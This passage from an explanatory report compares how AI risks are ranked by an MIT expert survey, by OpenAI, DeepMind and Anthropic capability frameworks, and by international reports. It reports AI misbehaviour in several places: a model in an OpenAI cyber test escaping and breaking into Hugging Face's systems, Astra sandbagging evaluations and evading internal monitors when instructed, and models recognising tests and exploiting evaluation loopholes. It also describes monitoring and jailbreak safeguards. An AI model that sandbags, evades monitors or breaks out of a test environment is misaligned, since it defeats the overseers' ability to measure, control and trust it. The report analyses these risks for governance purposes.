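| Governance failure | Outside the top five | About 14% | 5–10% |

False information is only 0.05 below the leaders on expected severity, but at least six risks have a higher chance of catastrophe. This can happen because very different forecasts can have the same average. Suppose experts give one risk 10, 10, 30, 30 and 20 points, from negligible to catastrophic, and give another 0, 10, 45, 40 and 5. Both have an expected severity of 3.4, but the first is four times as likely to be catastrophic. Misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values, ranks higher on chance of catastrophe than on expected severity, where it's outside the top five. Its chance of catastrophe is roughly level with that of competitive dynamics.

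At the other end, experts gave six of the 24 risks a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th by expected severity. AI welfare also got low ratings, but these mean little because none of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI system. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts.

The order changed again when all the experts, whatever their specialism, were asked separately to choose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, then power centralisation with 23.5%, disinformation with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality with 21.6% each. Overreliance came eighth. Only dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation are in the top five by expected severity, by chance of catastrophe in both scenarios, and by this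 measure of concern. This consistency is better evidence of their importance than their position in any one list.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* lets readers re-sort the risks by several of these measures. Its default bars show the average number of points out of 100 that experts gave to catastrophe. They are labeled as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", which is easy to misread. A bar of 21.5% means an average of 21.5 points, and some experts may have given none.

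### What mitigation changed

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The median reduction of 0.44 is almost nine times the gap between first and fifth place, so assumptions about mitigation matter more than the order of the top five.

Mitigation also changed which risks ranked highest. Panellists gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, the same as dangerous capabilities and as weapons and cyberattacks. They gave inequality and unemployment 11%, the same as power centralisation. They said these risks persist because large models need a lot of energy and AI's owners already have advantages. Environmental harm's high ranking is less certain than the others, though, because at most 34 people rated it.

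Competitive dynamics (races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems) fell by about ten percentage points. The researchers offer three possible reasons for the larger reductions. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or risks that start higher may have further to fall. The last reason can't fully explain the drop in competitive dynamics, which started lower than weapons and cyberattacks but fell slightly further.

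These reductions are hard to turn into policy advice because the researchers didn't specify any mitigations, so experts may have imagined different ones. One panellist objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear operators don't cut costs on safety. Another wondered whether people were just taking off a round five or ten points.

### How much the experts disagreed

The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts differed much more. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks is 12.4 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. If all 84 people who claimed expertise answered, the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically fall from the average, was about 29 points. The same rough calculation gives standard deviations of 20 to 29 points for the top five risks, each larger than the average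 for that risk. Since probabilities can't be negative, many experts must have given low figures while a minority gave very high ones.

The written comments show the same range. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe. Another gave discrimination no chance of catastrophe, dividing all 100 points between substantial and severe harm. On misalignment, some expected AI agents to be capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure by 2030, while others doubted that AI systems have goals of their own.

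The differences between risks are therefore smaller than the differences between experts. The average estimated chance of catastrophe ranges from somewhere above 5% for the lowest-ranked risk to 21.5% for the highest, a spread of less than 17 points. Averages over many people are more stable than individual answers, so some of the order is still informative. The average for dangerous capabilities is 8.7 points higher than for false information. If the two estimates are independent, that gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. But the gaps among dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and competitive dynamics are all below 1.5 standard errors. The figures support a high group and a low group, with no clear order within the high group.

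The paper doesn't break down severity by profession or region, and nine people from frontier companies would be too few for a reliable comparison. It does cite research on long-range forecasting in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. (Superforecasters are people with strong records of accurate prediction.)

Experts agreed more about who is exposed to the risks. They rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Agreement was strongest at the extremes, with the panel reaching consensus on 81% of its "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of its "moderately vulnerable" ones. The experts gave most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

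### Comparison with forecasters and companies

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, which the MIT researchers cite as 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. The MIT panel rated even its lowest-ranked risk at least 14 times as likely as the highest of these estimates. Some of the gap comes from how catastrophe was defined, since one tournament required 800 million deaths and the MIT panel required only a million, or an equivalent loss of another kind. The rest could come from differences in who answered.

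The researchers also compare their results with Metaculus, a forecasting website that asked whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. They conclude that the panel's estimates are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten. That is too loose to check the ranking, because the panel's highest estimate is only about four times its lowest. The comparisons also concern the size of the danger from AI, so they don't show whether forecasters would rank the 24 risks in the same order.

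Large companies emphasise different risks from the experts. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for the same risks. Of the top 100 companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination and 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, but only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities and none mentioned power centralisation or competitive dynamics. The researchers found no correlation between how many companies acknowledged a risk and the median expert's estimate of its chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm (−0.16, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.28). Companies often acknowledged only one of the experts' five most severe risks, weapons and cyberattacks.

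This is weak evidence against the experts' order. Saeri and colleagues point out that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that fall on the public. The sample also contains only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, a list of the gravest AI risks based on corporate reports would be very different from the experts' list. Even among the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment.

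### Who rated what

People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, as the researchers acknowledge. The ranking would not change if this raised every estimate by the same proportion, but each risk had a different set of raters. The ranking therefore compares weapons and cyber specialists' ratings of risks in their own field with environmental specialists' ratings of risks in theirs. If one group is more alarmed by temperament, or knows more about the worst cases, its risk ranks higher. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone considered all 24 risks, although many were judging risks outside their expertise.

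Selection matters even more for the size of the estimates. MIT argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require mitigation. This argument could hold even if experts greatly overestimated the chance of a million deaths, since even a 1% chance of that would be alarming. It's weaker for financial catastrophes. Comments on several risks refer to a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. One expert wrote that AI-enabled scams had already passed that threshold, which would mean that "catastrophe" includes the accumulated cost of ordinary fraud.

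Some panellists were also unsure whether to subtract AI's benefits from its harms, or to subtract the harm that would have happened without it. One panellist noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that was good overall. Another described a statistical estimate of kidney function that works less well for some patients, who may then die waiting for a transplant. If the realistic alternative is a blood test that their insurance won't cover, it's unclear how many of those deaths to attribute to the estimate.

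### Overlapping risks

Some of the 24 entries cover the same events. The researchers note that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons and cyberattacks. Other entries are causes of harm. One expert raised the severity of competitive dynamics after deciding that many disasters could be traced to companies cutting corners. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its consequences already appeared under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first ranks causes higher than the second does.

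Readers also can't add up the probabilities, because the risks overlap. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all 18 risks involved the same few disasters, the chance could be close to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The researchers didn't ask for this combined probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

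### Five years at an unstated speed

The estimates cover only harm before September 2030, which favours risks that are already causing damage. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern because the next five years might be the only chance to prevent the worst outcomes, even if those came later. Another expected catastrophically bad decisions about AI welfare, but in the 2030s. A risk can therefore score low on severity and still need urgent action.

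Neither scenario specified how fast AI would improve. "Business as usual" describes what institutions do about the risks, so each expert had to forecast the technology themselves. One assumed that by 2030 AI would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. Another expected many narrow systems with smaller failures, and so put less weight on the extremes. Two experts could agree about how dangerous a system would be and still give different answers because they expected it to arrive at different times. The final round ended before the 2026 tests in which AI agents broke into simulated company networks, so the cyberattack estimates don't reflect those results.

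Self-improvement is not listed separately among the 24 risks. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes AI development, alongside deception and several other abilities, and experts also mention recursive self-improvement in their comments on competitive dynamics and misalignment. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research might therefore score several risks higher, and might expect some harms by 2030 that others expect only later. A future survey could separate views about danger from views about speed by asking experts to distribute their 100 points twice, once for a specified slow rate of progress and once for a fast one.

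## How AI developers sort models into capability tiers

To decide how carefully to handle a new model, AI developers test what it can do and compare the results with descriptions of dangerous abilities that they wrote beforehand. They mostly avoid the question the MIT panel tried to answer, which is how likely each kind of catastrophe is. The main example here is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but this version appears to have still been in force when the company released Astra that September.

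### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Developers start sorting models into tiers by identifying a harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The financial figure is close to the one in the MIT panel's example of a catastrophe, but the figure for deaths is hundreds of times lower. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe under OpenAI's framework but far short of catastrophic on the panel's scale.

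Developers next write a threat model, which describes how AI could cause the harm. For example, someone with basic scientific training might want to spread a known disease but lack the skill to produce it, and a model might supply the missing help. Developers use the threat model to identify which ability to watch for. OpenAI's lower threshold for biology and chemistry is that a model gives such a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with a fixed baseline of what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before it, a long series of small improvements might never count as meaningful help.

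Because attackers would try to get as much as they could out of a model, OpenAI then tests for the ability using a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). The biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of a weapon. Automated tests come first, and each has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI can follow them with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the same model.

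OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results alongside any other evidence and recommends a level. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse that decision.

If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI has to choose safeguards and show that they work. It considers two ways the harm could happen. One is that a malicious user gets the model's help. OpenAI might argue that the model refuses such requests even when people use jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals), that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The other is that a misaligned model causes the harm on its own. OpenAI might then argue that the model can't do the task alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it can't access anything it could damage.

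The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase the framework does not quantify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, called the second version clearly better than the first but criticized it for barely addressing how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. This gap is serious because two groups could agree on what a model can do and how often its safeguards fail, yet disagree about releasing it, and the framework would give them no way to settle the disagreement.

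### Which risks get a tier

OpenAI sets tiers only for capabilities whose risks meet five criteria.

- The risk is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can describe how AI would lead to the harm.
- It is measurable, so tests of the capability closely track the potential for harm.
- It is severe by the definition above.
- It is "net new". Without frontier AI, the same people could not do the same harm at the same scale or cost.
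- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

Three areas qualify, namely biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Some risks are left out of the tiers for reasons that have little to do with their severity. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "Research Categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The same list includes autonomous replication, in which a model survives and spreads without human help, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. OpenAI thinks these could contribute to severe harm but considers its threat models or tests too immature for tiers. A risk's absence from the tiers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI considers it small.

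The most disputed omission is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, had tiers for it, including a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own beliefs. The second version removed them. OpenAI argues that many persuasion risks need society-wide responses and don't meet its criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to respond but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model to assess the argument. Its response called the reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a research category.

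The objection seems right, since a developer can measure a risk it can't solve alone. But OpenAI is also right that most harm from persuasion doesn't fit its definition. A model that slightly distorted what millions of people believed would do damage over years, with no clear point at which it became severe. OpenAI can argue for leaving out slow harms because there is time to notice them and respond after release. That argument is weaker if the damage is hard to undo by the time people agree it has happened, as in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating catastrophes.

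The criteria also exclude risks that no test of a single model could detect. The MIT panel's top five included competitive dynamics and centralised power, which depend on how companies and governments behave. A developer could keep every model within its tier's rules and still make both risks worse.

OpenAI has partly brought manipulation back in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It has no tiers for manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It has three tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said the Preparedness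 Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Two levels instead of four

The Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, and the table condenses what they mean in two of the three areas.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **General meaning** | Greatly strengthens an existing route to severe harm | Opens a new route with no ready precedent |
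| **Biology and chemistry** | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| **Cybersecurity** | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
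| **When safeguards must be sufficient** | Before release | During development too |

OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ in the kind of danger, not by a fixed multiple of risk, and a common High risk could in principle have a greater expected harm than a rare Critical one. The more useful difference is when the danger arises. A High model needs good security while OpenAI is building it, but most of the danger comes with release. A Critical model could do severe harm without being released, if someone stole it or if it misbehaved during training, so deciding not to release it isn't enough.

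OpenAI's first framework also had Low and Medium levels, which the company removed in 2025 because they played no part in its preparedness work. Under the original rules, it could release a model with either rating, so moving from Low to Medium triggered no new duty.

The simplification, however, took away a public sign that a model was getting closer to High. Scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a prepared system, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI treated both models as below High, so the ratings alone would not have shown outsiders this change.

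### Google DeepMind's separate levels

Google DeepMind follows much the same steps without a shared set of labels. Its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that, without safeguards, could heighten the risk of severe harm. The framework describes separate levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. DeepMind therefore doesn't have to claim that a level in cybersecurity is as serious as the same level in biology, which the evidence on severity could hardly support. However, separate levels are harder to summarise for people outside the field.

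DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its tests to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. OpenAI's Medium rating could have served a similar purpose if the company had required some action at that level, such as more frequent tests.

DeepMind and OpenAI both say they are concerned with severe harm from frontier models, but only DeepMind sets a threshold for manipulation. Each company chooses which capabilities to grade based partly on what it thinks it can measure and partly on what it thinks a developer is responsible for.

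### Anthropic's retreat from fixed levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. The chatbots of the time were ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Each level had its own security and deployment controls, and Anthropic planned to define higher levels as its models approached them.

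The comparison with biosafety is imperfect. A laboratory that handles a known virus can base its controls on decades of experience with how that virus spreads, but Anthropic had to choose controls for models that didn't exist yet and attacks nobody had tried. A list written too early might require expensive measures that didn't help and leave out an effective one.

Giving a whole model a single level also caused problems. In 2025 Anthropic remarked that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might become useful to a would-be bioterrorist long before it could do an AI researcher's job, or the other way round. If one level covers both abilities, the developer either applies strict controls where they aren't needed or waits for the second ability and applies them too late for the first. Anthropic had already begun to separate capabilities from safeguards in October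 2024, when it rewrote its policy so that a capability threshold described what a model could do and an ASL standard described the protection it needed.

In May 2025 Anthropic used the stricter ASL-3 standard for the first time, applying its protections to Claude Opus 4 mainly to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but acted because it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI later acted for the same reason with Astra.

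In the third version of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic stopped trying to define future levels by fixed lists of controls. The policy now puts more weight on what a developer should be able to show about the remaining risk, and Anthropic publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports. One reason for the change was that tests often didn't establish clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Another was that the highest levels might require more than one company could deliver, such as security good enough to keep out the best-resourced state hackers.

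These are good reasons for flexibility, but flexibility makes the policy harder to enforce. An outsider can check whether a company has installed a listed control far more easily than whether its argument about risk is sound. The same revision withdrew Anthropic's earlier promise to hold back training whenever its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic could have dropped the lists and kept that promise, so the difficulty of writing lists doesn't explain the whole change.

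### From below High to Critical in nine months

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings are a test of how a tier scheme copes with fast progress. On December 10, 2025, before it had rated any model High, OpenAI said it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach that level. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. It also rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. On August 7 the company said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed that rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

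Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so the test could not show how far the model's ability exceeded it. OpenAI also worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. The final rating relied heavily on the expert assessments.

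Meanwhile, in an accident during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, the agents running the test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model that escaped was not Astra. Since Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, the escaped model had a lower rating or none. OpenAI was not using its chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

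The framework had set out in April 2025 what should happen at Critical, so it's possible to compare the plan with the events.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements, and continued work that met them |
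| Expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework, then rated Astra using the existing thresholds |
| Sufficient safeguards during development | Added stronger isolation, limits on network access, and monitoring of all Astra runs that used tools |
| Sufficient safeguards before release | Added refusal training and misuse monitoring, restricted advanced cyber work, and judged the remaining risk acceptable |

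The measures required extra computing and delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the activity. OpenAI put the extra computing at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held its largest planned training run until August 28.

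Whether this satisfied the first row of the table depends on how literally one reads the framework's phrase "halt further development". On August 18, some Astra training and evaluation was continuing under the new requirements, while many other workloads remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Read literally, though, "halt" requires more than slowing down. In OpenAI's favour, it hadn't yet confirmed the Critical rating, and it was writing the missing requirements and stopping work that didn't meet them.

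On balance, OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the rule more closely than its wording. But it had published a detailed list of security controls for High models and doesn't appear to have published an equivalent standard for Critical models before it resumed work. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had added safeguards, but they had no earlier standard for judging whether those were enough. In late September, the company was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks frontier training should require, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

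The episode is also mixed evidence on whether tiers cause companies to act. The requirement to monitor every Astra run with tools followed directly from the August 7 judgement about Critical capability. But the two-week training pause came after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI cites both the judgement and the break-in as reasons for slowing down. A company with no tiers might also have paused after an accident like that.

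A rating also doesn't settle whether a company should release a model. Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had released the first Astra at the highest cyber tier, so the decision to hold back its successor must have depended on a finer distinction than the one between High and Critical.

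### How binding the tiers are

The main advantage of tiers is that a developer chooses them before it knows which model will reach them. By the time a model is ready, the company has spent a great deal on it and may have competitors close behind, so almost any argument for release will look attractive. Publishing a threshold makes it harder to change quietly. Critics could compare OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 with its text from April 2025 only because the company had published it.

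The commitment has limits, though, because OpenAI can amend its own framework. It may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents a full race to the bottom, but the least careful developer can still influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

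Such a clause is defensible, because restricting one more copy of a dangerous capability may do little good if the capability is already freely available elsewhere. But OpenAI would be judging how much its own restraint still mattered while that restraint was losing it customers.

### Capability as a stand-in for risk

A capability tier does not account for who uses a model or how well potential targets are defended, so the risk can change while the tier stays the same. For example, if hospitals and power companies used Astra to repair their software, an equally capable model a year later might be less dangerous but would still be rated Critical.

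OpenAI's two frameworks suggest that capability tiers are only loosely connected to severity. The Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a financial threshold at least a hundred times lower. Yet its second and third tiers for cyberattacks describe almost exactly the same abilities as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical tiers. If OpenAI had calculated how much harm each ability could cause, the two frameworks would probably have different capability thresholds. The thresholds seem more like informed judgements about when a model becomes worrying, with the harm figures added separately.

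Capability is still worth measuring, because a developer can test before release whether a model finds unknown flaws, but not how many criminals will try to use it next year. Capability tests can also justify ruling out some risks, because a model that can't do something even with its refusals removed won't do it for a user.

### Developers grading themselves

Each of these companies writes its own thresholds, chooses most of its tests and decides whether it has passed. Outside testers can help, and OpenAI's framework provides for them, but the company decides when a model needs deeper testing and whether suitable testers are available. Internal arrangements can also change without outsiders knowing what the change means. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026,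 *OpenAI preparedness team*). The public couldn't easily tell which account was right, which is awkward for a scheme that depends on the judgement of that kind of team.

Self-assessment also has a technical weakness, because a model may deliberately underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do badly on an evaluation without being caught when testers told it to. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks on instruction. These were adversarial tests, and they don't show that Astra does this of its own accord. Sandbagging casts much more doubt on low ratings than on high ones. Astra couldn't have faked the ability to break into a hardened browser, so this problem doesn't undermine its Critical rating in cybersecurity, but a future model could be rated below a threshold because it underperformed on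 purpose. The framework calls for tests that overcome sandbagging, or else a cautious assumed upper limit on the model's ability, which works only if someone can say what that limit is.

Independent reviewers have given the written frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 52%. Most companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, to say at what capability they would pause development, or to look systematically for risks they hadn't thought of.

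The gap between 35% and 52% is perhaps the most useful of these results, since companies could close it by copying one another. The remaining 48 points would take practices that none of them had yet written down. The scores are less informative about how safe any company is, because they grade documents. A company could do well by writing good procedures and ignoring them, or badly by having a vague policy despite excellent engineers. The criteria also favour numerical limits on risk, and nobody yet knows how to calculate most of the numbers this would require. Still, a stated limit would have helped with the hardest decision in the Astra case, when OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. Without a figure for "enough", even a reader who accepted all of its evidence couldn't check that conclusion.

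## How international reports and laws order AI risks

A developer can set its own risk tiers and change them when they no longer fit, but an international scientific report needs experts from dozens of countries to put their names to it, and a law has to state who must do what. The two main international reports on AI describe risks without ranking them. The European Union has written risk grades into law, and China has published a grading scheme as guidance.

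### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel, according to Bengio and colleagues. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The report contains no policy recommendations.

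Both editions group risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but the second covers fewer topics. The 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including a new UN panel, cover the broader concerns. The omission of privacy therefore doesn't mean that they judged it minor.

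The table condenses the 2026 edition's summary of its eight risks. The last column gives the approximate length of each risk's section.

| Risk | Evidence so far | What is unclear or could change | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | Well-documented cases of fraud, blackmail and sexual deepfakes | Little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is | 5 |
| Influence and manipulation | Documented but not yet widespread | May grow as capabilities improve | 7 |
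| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-associated groups use AI | Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Developers could not rule out that some models would help novices | How far material barriers still hold attackers back | 7 |
| Unreliability | Systems invent facts, write flawed code and give misleading advice | Failure rates are still too high for many high-stakes uses | 5 |
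| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities | Relevant abilities are improving, and tests may miss dangerous ones | 8 |
| Labour market | No effect on overall employment, but signs of lower demand for early-career workers in some occupations | Economists disagree about the size of future effects | 5 |
| Human autonomy | Early signs of weaker critical thinking and too much trust in AI | A small share of users of companion apps show more loneliness | 7 |

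Neither chapter order nor section length shows how the risks rank. The longest section covers loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues thought the AI systems of the time could not cause. Section length probably reflects how much there is to explain.

Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk in their report doesn't necessarily mean it is likely or severe, or that governments should act on it. Where they explain their scope and methods, they give no reason for leaving out a ranking. The closest they come is noting that the evidence varies considerably between risks. Yet they call understanding severity and likelihood "essential" for managing risk. They give governments much of the material for setting priorities but leave them to combine it.

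Experts' disagreement about loss of control shows how hard it would have been to rank the risks. The 2025 edition, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, said that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw it as a "modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high severity". The first group would put it near the bottom of a list and the other two near the top, so a middle position would represent none of them.

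The 2026 edition defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI could not yet do this, but they reported that more models could tell a test from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. Their judgement is therefore somewhat less reassuring, because it partly depends on tests that a model may recognise.

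The 2026 edition discusses AI that automates AI research mainly as a possible cause of faster progress. It includes four OECD scenarios for 2030.

- Progress stalls, and AI still needs substantial help from people to complete tasks.
- Progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant.
- Progress continues, and AI can do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, partly because AI coding tools contribute more and more to AI development.

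Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and don't say which is most likely. They report "minimal empirical understanding" of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Two of the unknowns are how much human oversight automated research would need and whether slow, large-scale experiments would hold it back.

Automated AI research is not among the eight risks in the table or the 24 in the MIT survey. The omission makes sense in a list of harms, since faster research hurts nobody directly. But someone who planned only from the list would miss a development that could make several of the harms happen sooner, all at once.

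### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members, who include scientists from the United States, China and Russia, serve in a personal capacity. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the panel (2026).

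The UN report does not independently confirm the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs the older report and co-chairs the UN panel. At least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, which the panel cites repeatedly.

The UN scientists' mandate is to document scientific agreement and disagreement without prescribing policy. The General Assembly also limited it to non-military matters, so their report leaves out autonomous weapons. This omission doesn't show that the UN's scientists were less worried than the MIT experts, who put a category that includes such weapons near the top of their list.

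The UN panel sorts its findings into seven domains, such as economics, human rights and child safety. Loss of control shares a domain with cybersecurity, synthetic media and electronic waste, so readers can't infer a risk's relative severity from its domain. The panel writes that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but it doesn't explain how it chose them or explicitly say why it didn't rank them.

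It does make strong claims within individual domains. On human rights and democracy, it calls concentrated power and the loss of a shared reality "foundational threats to democratic society". It says the most urgent change needed in governance is to move from regulating content to regulating the design of persuasive systems. The panel doesn't compare these threats with those in other domains, so its strong wording doesn't place them at the top of an overall ranking.

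The panel leaves readers to judge how the risks compare, which is hard because the evidence for each is of a different kind. It reports that sexual deepfakes have affected an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries. It warns that catastrophes may happen if AI capabilities keep advancing faster than risk management. On biological and chemical weapons, it cites studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but says the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

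The panel expresses more concern about loss of control than the February report does. It writes that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't adequately manage it. The panel also notes that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress. It argues that this makes loss of control more likely, because people would find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them.

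The argument indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research, since a developer could use AI to write most of its routine code and still wait just as long for experiments to finish. The panel lists self-improving agents among possible long-term developments but gives no date.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

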